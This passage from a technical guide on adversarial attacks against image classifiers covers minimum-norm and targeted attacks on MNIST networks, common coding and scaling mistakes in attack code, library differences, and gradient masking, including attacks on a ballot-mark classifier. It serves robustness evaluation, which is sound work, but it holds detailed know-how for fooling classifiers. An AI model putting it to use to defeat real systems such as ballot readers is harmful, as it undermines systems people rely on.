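σ-zero approximates the number of changed pixels by counting a change of 0.3 as 0.99 of a pixel, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. This approximation has a gradient, but it tends to leave many tiny changes, so after each step σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the network misclassifies the image and falls while it doesn't. σ-zero doesn't need a c to tune, because the misclassification loss drops to zero once the network misclassifies the image, leaving only the pixel count to reduce.

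On two adversarially trained MNIST networks, σ-zero changed a median of 16 pixels for the first and 9 for the second, compared with 29 and 24 for FMN at the same number of steps. With at most 24 pixels changed, σ-zero fooled the second network on 98% of test images, while FMN fooled it on 51%. In the AttackBench results that Cinà and colleagues summarised in 2025, σ-zero and DDN were among the four attacks that consistently did best, but those tests used photographs rather than digits.

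### MiniFool and the cost of a change

Penalty methods are still in use. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, developed one for checking classifiers in particle physics, where a change is plausible only if it is small compared with the measurement error. Their attack minimises

(1/N) Σⱼ (δⱼ / σⱼ)² + β(p − g)²

Here N is the number of pixels, σⱼ is the uncertainty of pixel j, p is the probability of the network's original prediction and g is the desired value of p, normally 0. The weight β is 1 by default. If a change would add more to the loss than it removes, the attack doesn't change the network's answer, so a failed attack doesn't mean that no adversarial input exists.

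In the MNIST example, the attack altered a correctly read 9 so that the network read it as a 4 with 93% probability. Each pixel's uncertainty was 20% of its brightness, which gives black pixels zero uncertainty. Any change to a black pixel would make the penalty infinite, so the attack should alter only the ink. In an image with 150 grey or white pixels, each could still change by 46% of its brightness before the penalty reached 1, which is about the largest possible improvement in the second term.

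Flek and colleagues did not keep the altered digits within the original range of grey values, so the results may not be valid images. The example illustrates the method, but the sizes of its perturbations aren't comparable with the distances above.

MiniFool lowers the score of the digit the network predicted, whether or not that digit is correct. On images the network initially misclassified, the attack produced the correct label about 80% of the time. Code that counts every changed answer as a successful attack would include those corrections.

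### Choosing the wrong digit

PGD becomes a targeted attack with the same two changes as FGSM, the target digit t in the loss and a minus sign before the step:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, t)))

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct digit, which lowers that digit's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. For the unaltered 7, the push towards "1" is about 22 times as strong as the push towards any other wrong digit, because "1" starts with a higher logit. The overall gradient is also tiny because the network is so confident. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen digit, which pushes that digit's logit up at nearly full strength from the first step, even if its probability is close to zero.

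Some target digits are much harder to reach than others. In Carlini and Wagner's results, the hardest target needed almost twice the L2 change of the easiest and about four times as many changed pixels. The difference affects weak attacks most. When Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest successful ε, FGSM reached a random target for 42% of images and the hardest target for none. An iterated version always reached both, with an average L∞ distance of 0.19 for the random target and 0.26 for the hardest.

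In their sample of one image per digit, turning a 7 into a "6" was the hardest case, and the change was visible even under L2. This is plausible because a 6 has a closed loop where a 7 has a single stroke. But one image per digit is too few to rank all 90 pairs. A fair comparison needs many images for each pair and has to report failures as well as distances.

Rony and colleagues' results show why a comparison of mean distances should also include failure rates. Against the hardest digit, the Carlini and Wagner attack with 100 steps and a single value of c succeeded on 31.7% of images, with a mean distance of 2.61. DDN with 100 steps succeeded on all images, with a mean distance of 2.60.

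### Using nine targets to strengthen an untargeted attack

Running a targeted attack towards each of the nine wrong digits and keeping the result nearest to the original image gives an untargeted attack, because the network reads the nearest misread image as one of those nine digits. Carlini and Wagner regarded the usual untargeted search as a faster but often less accurate substitute for this method.

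The digit with the second-highest score is not always the one that takes the smallest change to reach. Suppose the network reads an image as a 7. The score for "1" trails by 6.9 and the gap closes by 4.6 per unit of L2 distance, while the score for "9" trails by 10 and its gap closes by 8 per unit. The "1" would catch up at a distance of 1.5, but the "9" would catch up at 1.25. An untargeted search starts by moving towards "1" and may never find the nearer 9, whereas a search targeted at "9" moves towards it from the start.

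Nine DDN runs of 100 steps each take 900 gradients per image, one-sixtieth as many as one full Carlini and Wagner search. Keeping the untargeted result as a tenth candidate guarantees that the combined attack is never worse than the untargeted attack alone. For a fixed budget, AutoAttack's targeted runs serve the same purpose.

### Images that start as noise or blank

The same gradients can also generate an image from random noise or a blank field by raising the score of a chosen digit until the network is confident. Because the search has no original digit, the result isn't an adversarial input in the sense used here and shouldn't be counted in robust accuracy. PGD's random start is different because it lies within ε of a real digit.

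Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that an MNIST network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence although people could see no digit in them. An evolutionary algorithm produced these images in fewer than 50 rounds by making random changes and keeping those that raised the score. People often cite them as a result of gradient search, but the paper's gradient-based images were for a network trained on photographs.

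Carlini and Wagner used gradient search to look for the smallest change that would make their MNIST network classify an all-black or all-white image as each digit. None of the resulting images was recognisable. Without any change, the network already classified the all-black image as a "1" and the all-white image as an "8".

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, including the vast areas that contain no digits. An image in those areas can lie far from any boundary between classes and get a confident answer, because the network learned only to tell digits apart. They added an eleventh class for such images and retrained the network, but after 15 rounds the evolutionary search still found new ones.

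Skycak's *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment* describes a small MNIST network in which the patterns that most strongly activated the output units looked like noise. Adding the pattern for "0" to a correctly classified 7 made the network classify it as a 0. The combined image is an adversarial input only if a person still sees the 7, and the noise pattern alone is never an adversarial input.

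## Scaling mistakes, coding mistakes and differences between attack libraries

Many mistakes in attack code produce no error message, and the program still prints a reasonable-looking accuracy for each budget. PyTorch's tutorial contained such a mistake for years.

### The fault in the PyTorch tutorial

Until June 2023, Inkawhich's tutorial fed its network images on the wrong scale. The weights came from PyTorch's MNIST example, which trains on normalised images, but the tutorial's data loader only divided the grey levels by 255. The network therefore received 0 for black and 1 for white, instead of −0.424 and 2.821. The tutorial reported these results:

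| ε | Accuracy before the repair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.10% |
| 0.05 | 94.26% |
| 0.10 | 85.10% |
| 0.15 | 68.26% |
| 0.20 | 43.01% |
| 0.25 | 20.82% |
| 0.30 | 8.69% |

The results came from running the network on low-contrast images unlike any it had trained on, yet nothing in the table looks wrong. The clean accuracy of 98.10% is only slightly low for a small convolutional network, because the digits keep their shapes when they lose contrast. The attack was also self-consistent, since the budget was in pixel units and clipping to between 0 and 1 was correct for those images.

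The repaired code normalises the images in the data loader and converts them back to pixel units only for the FGSM step and the clipping. Accuracy at ε = 0.30 is now 14.11% with the February 2026 weights. The architecture also changed, so the increase may not be due to normalisation. The old network had layers of 10 and 20 feature maps and a hidden layer of 50 units, with 21,840 parameters in total. The new one has about 55 times as many. To isolate the effect of normalisation, someone would have to run the same weights with and without it.

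Inkawhich's commentary doesn't match the current results because it still describes the old table, whose figures do pass 10% between 0.25 and 0.30.

### Budgets in normalised units

The mean in PyTorch's normalisation formula cancels in the difference between two images, so only the standard deviation affects the size of a perturbation:

change in pixel units = 0.3081 × change in normalised units

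Code that adds 0.3 to a normalised image therefore changes each pixel by 0.3 × 0.3081 = 0.092, less than a third of the intended budget. To change each pixel by 0.3 in pixel units, the code has to add 0.3 / 0.3081 = 0.974.

| Intended budget (pixel units) | Correct value in normalised units | Actual budget if the conversion is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.162 | 0.015 |
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.031 |
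| 0.20 | 0.649 | 0.062 |
| 0.30 | 0.974 | 0.092 |

The error makes a network look far more robust than it is. Someone who forgot the conversion would run the attack at an effective ε of 0.092 instead of 0.3. Interpolating linearly between the tutorial's February 2026 results at ε = 0.05 and 0.10, they would report an accuracy of about 89% for ε = 0.3, where the true result is 14.11%.

PGD's step size needs the same conversion. L2 budgets shrink by the same factor, but L0 budgets don't change, because they only count changed pixels. For colour photographs, no single factor converts the budget, because each colour channel has its own standard deviation.

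### Clipping on the wrong scale

The limits for valid brightness also move, from 0 and 1 to −0.424 and 2.821. Code that clips normalised values to between 0 and 1 damages the image even at ε = 0:

| Original brightness | Normalised value | After clipping to 0–1 | Resulting brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −0.424 | 0 | 0.131 |
| 0.25 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.199 | 1 | 0.439 |
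| 1 (white) | 2.821 | 1 | 0.439 |

The background turns dark grey and the strokes turn mid-grey. White pixels change by 0.561 in pixel units, even though the attacker set a budget of zero.

The same clipping can cancel the attack. The contributor who repaired the tutorial remarked that attacking normalised images without converting them back left accuracy at 98 to 99%. Clipping would explain this if the code still limited values to between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel moves from −0.424 to either −0.724 or −0.124, and clipping turns both into 0. A white pixel moves to 2.521 or 3.121, and both become 1. After clipping, the gradient's sign affects only pixels with an original brightness between about 0.04 and 0.53, which on MNIST are mostly the thin grey edges of the strokes. The network then receives a low-contrast digit with values from 0 to 1, much like the old tutorial's images, and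 usually classifies it correctly.

Leaving out the clipping causes the opposite error. In *Test with the reprocessed image*, a question about a public collection of attack code, juicecwc (2018) pointed out that the program classified the attack's raw output. juicecwc also supplied the missing lines, which convert the image back to pixel units, clip it and normalise it again. Without them, an attack's success may depend on pixels darker than black.

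### Why the sign survives normalisation and the size does not

Write n = (x − μ) / σ for the normalised pixel, where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂x = (1/σ) · ∂L/∂n = 3.25 · ∂L/∂n

Since σ is positive, the two derivatives have the same sign. A three-pixel gradient of (0.8, −0.4, 0.1) in pixel units becomes (0.246, −0.123, 0.031) in normalised units, and the sign step is (+, −, +) either way. The L2 step also keeps its direction on MNIST because every pixel has the same σ.

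The gradient's size matters when a method uses the gradient without rescaling it. Suppose an attack moves each pixel by α times its derivative. In normalised units, the derivative is 3.25 times smaller and each unit of movement changes the brightness by 3.25 times less, so the total change in brightness is 3.25² ≈ 10.5 times too small.

Distances can be misread too. In the earlier example, FMN estimated the distance to the boundary as 6.9 / 4.6 = 1.5. In normalised units the gradient's length is 1.42 instead of 4.6, so the estimate becomes 4.87. Both numbers are correct on their own scale, but anyone who compares 4.87 with published distances will think the network is about three times as robust as it is.

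Even the gradient's sign is reliable only if the code computes the gradient at the image the network is meant to receive. In the fast.ai forum thread *Calculating gradients when training=False in the callback (Solved)*, the posted FGSM code converts the image to pixel units and then feeds it to the network without normalising it again, so it computes the gradient at a low-contrast version of the image. That version may activate different hidden units, so some signs can be wrong, and the attack is probably weaker than it should be.

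A second user in the thread adapted the code to MNIST and made the opposite mistake. The data loader didn't normalise the images, but the attack code still reversed normalisation using fast.ai's stored MNIST constants. If these were both 0.15, as another fast.ai user had reported, the code would have compressed brightness into the range from 0.15 to 0.30, applied a budget of 8/255 = 0.031, and divided by 0.15 when converting back. The real budget would then have been 0.031 / 0.15 = 0.21, almost seven times the stated one. Clipping to the range 0 to 1 would have had no effect, because the compressed values never came near either limit, so a black pixel could end at −0.21.

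### Putting normalisation inside the model

The simplest protection is to make normalisation the network's first step:

```
class PixelModel(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, net):
        super().__init__()
        self.net = net

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.net((x - 0.1307) / 0.3081)

model = PixelModel(net).eval()
```

Everything outside the model is then in pixel units. The budget is 0.3, the valid range is 0 to 1, and backpropagation applies the factor of 3.25 automatically. The data loader must no longer normalise the images, or they will be normalised twice. Measuring clean accuracy again after the change detects most such mistakes.

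Attack libraries are designed for this arrangement. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, requires images between 0 and 1. Foolbox can do the normalisation itself, and its example script *single attack pytorch resnet18* passes it the mean and standard deviation along with bounds of 0 and 1. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, if the user's own model correctly classifies an image that the library returned as adversarial, the most likely cause is a difference in preprocessing. Passing one image through both the user's model and the library's wrapped version and comparing the logits can reveal such a difference.

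### A step in the wrong direction

An untargeted attack adds the sign step and a targeted attack subtracts it. Reversing the sign makes an untargeted attack increase the network's confidence in the correct digit and makes a targeted attack push the image away from the target.

Formulas from different papers are easy to combine wrongly because papers define the loss differently. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) uses ln p_y as its loss, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so its untargeted FGSM has a minus sign. Copying that minus sign into code that computes ordinary cross-entropy produces an attack that pushes the image towards its correct class. PyTorch's optimisers cause a similar problem because they minimise the loss by default. An untargeted attack that uses Adam must either minimise the negative cross-entropy or set `maximize=True`.

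If the sign of the gradient step is reversed, accuracy stays close to its clean value however large the budget is. If the code also attacks images the network already misclassifies, accuracy can even rise above the clean value, because the attack corrects some errors. Printing the loss before and after one small step shows whether the sign is right, since the loss should rise in an untargeted attack and fall in a targeted one.

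### An optimiser that changes the weights

Attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's use an optimiser to change the image. Training code normally creates its optimiser with `Adam(model.parameters())`, and copying that line into an attack updates the network's weights instead of the image. The correct line is `Adam([delta])`, where `delta` is the perturbation, or the variable w in Carlini and Wagner's version.

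Adam's first step moves almost every variable with a nonzero gradient by the full learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. PyTorch gives the 128-unit layer of Inkawhich's network starting weights between −1/√9,216 and 1/√9,216, or about ±0.0104. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves these weights by nearly as much as the largest starting value. The network soon misclassifies almost everything, so the code reports a very high attack success rate.

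The clearest symptom is a perturbation of zero on images that count as successes. Clean accuracy is also lower after the attack. Calling `requires_grad_(False)` on every weight before the attack prevents the mistake, because the optimiser then has no weight gradients to use.

A less obvious version of this error occurs when the optimiser is given the right variable but the code later replaces it. The line `delta = delta.clamp(-eps, eps)` creates a new tensor, but the optimiser still refers to the old one, so its updates no longer reach the image. Clipping the existing tensor in place, with `delta.data.clamp_(-eps, eps)`, avoids this.

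### Gradients that accumulate

PyTorch adds each new gradient to the stored one instead of replacing it. This is convenient for training on several small batches before one update, but harmful in a PGD loop. Suppose the derivative for one pixel changes sign at the third step:

| Step | New derivative | Accumulated value | Correct move | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | + | + |
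| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | + | + |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | − | + |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | − | + |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | − | − |

The pixel moves the wrong way for two steps. Gradient accumulation is hard to notice because the attack still works, though less well. It is like momentum without decay.

People who turn the tutorial's FGSM code into PGD are likely to make this mistake. The tutorial calls `model.zero_grad()`, which clears the gradients of the weights but not the gradient of the image. This does no harm in FGSM, because each image needs only one backward pass, but in a loop that reuses the same image tensor, the old gradient stays. Older attack code often cleared it with PyTorch's `zero_gradients` function. According to a comment in the Torchattacks source code, PyTorch deprecated this function from version 1.9, so Torchattacks defines its own.

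One way to test for accumulation is to run the backward pass twice on the same image without changing it. The second gradient should equal the first, and if it is twice as large, the code is accumulating. The function `torch.autograd.grad` avoids the problem because it returns the gradient directly without storing it:

```
x_adv = x + torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)
x_adv = x_adv.clamp(0, 1)
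for step in range(steps):
    x_adv = x_adv.detach().requires_grad_(True)
    loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x_adv), y)
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x_adv)
    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * g.sign()
    x_adv = torch.max(torch.min(x_adv, x + eps), x - eps)
    x_adv = x_adv.clamp(0, 1)
x_adv = x_adv.detach()
```

The loop has no optimiser, so it can't change the weights. The `detach()` call at the start of each step stops PyTorch from keeping the history of all earlier steps in memory.

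### No gradient for the image

The fast.ai thread began with an image that received no gradient during validation, although the user had set `requires_grad=True` on it and the same code worked during training. The gradient was missing because fast.ai runs validation under `torch.no_grad()`, which stops PyTorch from recording the operations it needs for backpropagation. Wrapping the attack in `torch.enable_grad()` solved the problem.

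The same thread contains two fixes that don't work. The user tried setting `requires_grad` on the loss, which removed the error message but left the image's gradient as `None` because PyTorch still had no record connecting the loss to the image. Another user suggested reading the gradient from the model's first parameter, but that is a weight gradient, which for Inkawhich's network would have 32 grids of 3 by 3 values instead of one value per pixel.

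The recorded history also breaks if the code converts the image to a NumPy array, copies it with `torch.tensor` or calls `detach()` between the image and the loss. PyTorch usually stops with an error, but some programs replace a missing gradient with zeros. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and accuracy is identical at every budget. A reversed sign can also keep accuracy nearly constant, but the perturbation then has its full size, so printing the largest pixel change distinguishes the two faults.

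A flat line can also come from testing the wrong images. A second user in the thread ran the attack, then ran the model on the validation set and found that its predictions hadn't changed. The attack code altered each batch only as it was being processed, so the stored images stayed clean.

### Softmax applied twice

If the network already outputs probabilities, PyTorch's cross-entropy function applies softmax a second time. The loss then can't fall below 1.46, the value from the earlier check on the average loss. It also has a maximum, which occurs when the network gives a wrong digit a probability of 1:

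ln(e + 9) = 2.46

For the earlier image of a 7, the attack raises the correctly computed loss from 0.0014 to 1.25. With a second softmax, the loss rises from 1.46 to 2.14. A loss that stays between 1.46 and 2.46 regardless of the attack is therefore a reliable sign of a second softmax.

The extra softmax affects FGSM and PGD differently. When the network is very confident in the correct digit, the extra softmax multiplies all the derivatives by nearly the same factor, about 0.85, so FGSM takes almost the same step. Later in a PGD run, the gradient fades as the correct digit's probability approaches zero, so little of it remains once the attack has succeeded.

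Passing probabilities instead of logits does more harm to the Carlini and Wagner attack. Its penalty is designed to compare logits, and one digit's probability can't exceed another's by more than 1. Setting κ = 5 requires a lead of 5, so the penalty never reaches its minimum. The fix is to remove the softmax from the end of the network and apply it only when displaying probabilities.

Log-probabilities, however, are harmless. Inkawhich's network ends with `log_softmax`, and applying cross-entropy to its output gives the correct loss. Cross-entropy applies log-softmax again, but the probabilities already add up to 1, so this subtracts ln 1 = 0 from each value. The differences between the digits' log-probabilities also equal the differences between their logits, so attacks based on the logit margin work as usual.

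### Rounding when saving an image

An attack produces fractional brightness values, but an ordinary image file stores only 256 grey levels. Bonnet and colleagues examined 25 papers on adversarial inputs from two 2019 computer vision conferences and found that 88% proposed attacks whose outputs were not valid digital images. They showed that when ε is below half a grey level, rounding to the nearest level cancels FGSM, since every pixel returns to its original value. When ε is between half a level and one level, rounding enlarges every change to a full level. In their examples on photographs, most images attacked with PGD were no longer adversarial after being saved as PNG files.

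Usual MNIST budgets are much larger. Half a grey level is 0.5 / 255 = 0.002 in pixel units, or 2% of a budget of 0.1. Rounding won't cancel such an attack, but it can push the image slightly over the budget:

| Budget ε | In grey levels | Brightening after rounding | In pixel units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 13 | 0.0510 |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 26 | 0.1020 |
| 0.15 | 38.25 | 38 | 0.1490 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 51 | 0.2000 |
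| 0.30 | 76.5 | 77 | 0.3020 |

A strict check would reject the images at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. A budget that is a whole number of levels, such as 76/255 (about 0.298), avoids the problem for FGSM.

Minimum-norm attacks are more sensitive to rounding because they stop just past the boundary. If all 784 pixels have fractional values, rounding adds noise to each with a standard deviation of about 0.29 levels, or 0.0011 in pixel units. With a margin gradient of length 4.6, this noise typically shifts the margin by 0.0011 × 4.6 = 0.005. If the network misreads an image by a margin of only 0.001, rounding may therefore restore the correct classification. Setting κ to 0.1 in the Carlini and Wagner attack leaves a margin about twenty times the typical shift.

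Bonnet and colleagues developed a more careful rounding method that can round each pixel up or down. It uses the gradient to rank pixels by how much they would help the attack per unit of added distortion, then searches for the smallest distortion that keeps the image misclassified. The search took at most 18 forward passes per photograph and preserved most of the attacks' success. On MNIST, a small κ is usually enough.

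### Other faults in saved images

The code that writes the file can add errors of its own. Forum threads about PyTorch's image functions document several, some of them in older versions:

- In *Concerns of the utils.save_image in the DCGAN example*, the quoted code cuts off decimals instead of rounding. Darkening a pixel by 25.5 levels then darkens it by 26, while brightening it by 25.5 brightens it by only 25.
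- In *Torchvision.utils.save_image modifed the input tensor in place*, saving an image also multiplied the tensor in memory by 255. Any later test on that tensor would use values up to 255. Saving a copy, with `x_adv.clone()`, prevents this.
- In *A small bug for torchvision.transforms*, the conversion to 8 bits had no clipping, so values below 0 wrapped round to the top of the scale. A value of −1.34 became 255, which is white. A black pixel that an unclipped attack darkened by 0.1 would end at about 231, almost white.

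Another common mistake is saving a normalised image without converting it back, as a user describes in *Save normalized tensor to png in a loop*. With MNIST's constants, every pixel with an original brightness below 0.131 becomes black in the file, and every pixel above 0.439 becomes white. If an attack brightened the black background by 0.1, the background would still be black in the saved picture, and the change would be invisible.

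Reloading the file catches all of these faults. The network should still misclassify the reloaded image, and no pixel should differ from the original by more than the budget. The file has to be in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression changes the pixels again.

### Plots that rescale brightness

By default, Matplotlib, the usual plotting library for Python, stretches its colour map over the range of the data, so the smallest value in an image becomes black and the largest becomes white. If incorrect clipping has reduced an image to greys between 0.131 and 0.439, the plot still looks like a normal black-and-white digit.

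Plots of the perturbation alone are even more misleading. With automatic scaling, a perturbation of ±0.01 looks the same as one of ±0.3, because both run from black to white. Someone comparing plots of two attacks can't tell which made the larger change.

SciPy's *Common Errors* recommends setting the colour limits by hand when comparing images. For digits in pixel units, the call is `imshow(img, cmap="gray", vmin=0, vmax=1)`. For perturbations, limits of −0.3 and 0.3 in every plot show unchanged pixels as mid-grey and let readers compare perturbations made with different budgets. The tutorial's plotting line sets no limits, but this rarely matters there because most of its altered digits still contain both fully black and fully white pixels.

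### Defaults that don't suit MNIST

A library's default settings can give misleading results even when its code has no errors. By default, Torchattacks runs PGD with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 10 steps. These settings are common for small colour photographs, but a budget of 8/255 (0.031) is only about a tenth of the 0.3 usually used on MNIST. Judging by Hummel and colleagues' PGD results at nearby budgets, the default attack would leave their network about 96% accurate.

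Changing only the budget to 0.3 doesn't solve the problem, because ten steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 0.078 from its random start, while its allowed interval can be 0.6 wide. Crossing that interval in 40 steps requires a step size of at least 0.015.

Libraries also differ in what ε means. In the version of Foolbox that its FAQ describes, ε is a fraction of the range between the smallest and largest valid pixel values. An ε of 0.1 then means 0.1 for images between 0 and 1, and 25.5 for images between 0 and 255. Using the same ε in a library with absolute units gives a different attack unless the pixel values run from 0 to 1. With any library, users can check the scale without relying on the documentation by measuring the largest pixel change in the returned images.

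Libraries also differ in how they record failed attacks and images that the network already misclassifies. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, Foolbox doesn't run the attack and returns the image with a distance of 0. If the attack fails, it returns no image and an infinite distance. Both conventions are sensible, but a program that leaves out the zeros will report a larger mean distance than one that includes them.

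### How AttackBench compares implementations

AttackBench measures how much the choice of implementation matters. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about twenty gradient attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' original code. The tests used five networks for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and most settings stayed at their defaults.

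Their score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved. For each image, they take the shortest distance found by any implementation. These distances give the lowest known curve of accuracy against budget. If A is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, the score is

(A·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A·ε₀ − area under the best curve)

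where both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose the best distances for the five images from the previous section are 0, 0.9, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.2. Clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 2.2, so A·ε₀ = 1.76, and the area under the best curve is 1.16. A weaker attack finds distances of 0, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.6. The last distance counts as 2.2 because the curve stops at ε₀, so the area is 6.8 / 5 = 1.36. The attack's score is (1.76 − 1.36) / (1.76 − 1.16) = 0.67, or 67%. An attack's overall score is its average over all the networks for a dataset.

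The largest differences that Cinà and colleagues discuss are for APGD. The L1 norm in the first row is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and AdvLib is another public library.

| Norm and dataset | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART) | One random start against five |
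| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% (original code) | 77.5% (ART) | One random start against five |
| L2, ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original code) | Rescaled logit margin against cross-entropy |
| L∞, ImageNet | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) | Rescaled logit margin against cross-entropy |

Extra random starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the available computation. APGD uses a fixed ε, so AttackBench had to run it up to ten times per image to search for the smallest ε that succeeds. That leaves about 200 passes per run, enough for 100 steps. With five starts of 100 steps each, a failed run would need 1,000 passes, so only two would fit within the limit and the search would end before trying the smaller values of ε.

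ART's low score therefore comes mostly from its default setting under a strict limit. It doesn't show that ART's APGD would be weak at one chosen budget with plenty of computation. In the L1 comparison, part of the gap may also come from the algorithm itself, because the 90.9% score is for a version of APGD designed for that norm.

The ranking reversed on ImageNet. The original code, which did very well on CIFAR-10, scored below 40%, while AdvLib's version of the same attack scored above 95%. AdvLib uses the rescaled logit margin as its default loss, while the original code uses cross-entropy. No library was best everywhere, and a user could not have predicted which one would fail without checking the loss setting.

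Other differences added computation or crashed the program. Some versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack and of FAB compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes per step. One pass on the difference gives the same result. In Torchattacks, DeepFool crashed on batches in which a label equalled the number of classes, as would happen on MNIST if someone numbered the digits from 1 to 10. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashed while returning the image to the allowed region.

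AttackBench didn't include MNIST, so its scores don't show which library is best for digits. Its limit of 2,000 passes also puts methods that need more computation at a disadvantage. Rony and colleagues' full Carlini and Wagner search used 54,007 gradients per MNIST image, 27 times AttackBench's total allowance.

Cinà and colleagues advise users to examine an implementation before relying on it. On MNIST, a quick check is to run two libraries on the same 100 images with the same loss, step size, number of steps and number of random starts. The distances should be similar for nearly every image. Comparing them image by image is better than comparing averages, because two attacks can have the same average and fail on different images. If one library's distances are about 3.25 times the other's, one of them is probably working in normalised units.

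## When the search fails although an adversarial input exists

Correct attack code can still miss adversarial inputs well within the budget. The search relies on the input gradient, and in some networks that gradient is zero, random or misleading. Researchers call this gradient masking. It makes a network look robust, but an attacker who uses a different search method can still fool the network.

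### When a probability rounds to 1

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to digit i's logit is the dᵢ defined earlier. It equals the digit's probability, with 1 subtracted if the digit is the correct one. Backpropagation computes the pixel derivatives from these ten values, so if all ten are zero, every pixel's derivative is zero too.

In exact arithmetic, softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can. If only two digits matter and the correct digit's logit is larger by m, its probability is 1 / (1 + e^−m). The 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so once m exceeds about 16.6, the sum 1 + e^−m rounds to 1 and so does the probability. Because 32-bit numbers can be very close to 0, the wrong digit's probability doesn't round to 0 until m reaches about 87 or 104, depending on how the hardware treats the very smallest numbers.

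| Margin | Wrong digit's probability | Derivative for the correct digit's logit | Derivative for the wrong digit's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.0010 | −0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

FGSM and PGD change no pixels at a margin of 110, and at a margin of 20 they move some pixels in the wrong direction. For example, a pixel in a single-layer classifier might have weight 0.4 towards the correct digit and 0.3 towards the wrong one. Brightening it raises the correct digit's score more, so the true derivative of the loss is negative. The computed derivative omits the correct digit's contribution and is therefore positive, so the attack brightens a pixel that it should darken. An early symptom is a loss of exactly 0, which appears as soon as the correct digit's probability rounds to 1.

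The usual remedy is to minimize the logit margin, whose derivatives with respect to the two leading logits are 1 and −1 however confident the network is. Dividing all ten logits by a constant before computing the loss also works. For example, dividing by 10 reduces a margin of 110 to 11 without changing the network's answer. Double precision only raises the two thresholds to margins of about 37 and 708.

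One early defence, defensive distillation, depended on this effect. It divides the logits by a constant during training but not afterwards. With a constant of 40, a margin of 6.9 in training becomes 276 in use. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues rebuilt the defence on MNIST and attacked 100 images. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 95% of them correctly classified, and APGD on the same loss left 99%. When PGD used the logits directly, accuracy fell to 1%, and APGD on the rescaled logit margin brought it to 0%. The paper gives the budget as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another. At 0.5 any network should fail, so the contrast between the losses is better evidence than the 1% accuracy alone.

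### A saturated tanh

Saturation can also occur before the softmax. In the PyTorch forum thread *Zero gradients when trying to implement FGSM*, a user had trained an MNIST network that had 2,000 hidden units and passed its ten outputs through a tanh and then a softmax. The input gradient was zero with all three losses the user tried. Someone who ran an untrained copy got normal gradients, because the fault appeared only after training.

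The user found that the tanh outputs had become exactly 1 and −1, where the derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh², is zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to 1 once its input exceeds about 9. The softmax was not saturated, because with an output of 1 for the correct digit and −1 for the other nine, the correct digit's probability is only e / (e + 9/e) = 0.45. The loss is then 0.80 and its derivatives at the softmax are large, but backpropagation multiplies them by zero at the tanh.

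Deleting the tanh restored the gradients. This hardly changes the network's answers, since tanh keeps the scores in the same order unless rounding makes two of them equal. A logit-margin loss computed from the scores after the tanh would not have helped, because the loss has to use the values that enter the saturated function.

### The ballot classifiers

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found the same weakness in undefended networks. Their classifiers use a 40 by 50 pixel image to decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a US ballot. For one marked bubble, the convolutional network ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The second class therefore had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which became zero in the computation, as did the gradient. For a similar-looking mark, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1. The second class then had a probability of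 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic can store, so the gradient stayed nonzero.

When they trained this network only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, all 1,000 bubbles they attacked had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD. They then ran APGD with two losses, cross-entropy and the plain logit margin. (The usual rescaled margin needs at least three classes.) The table shows the remaining accuracy.

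| Network and training images | Loss | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Logit margin | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear and borderline | Cross-entropy | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Logit margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
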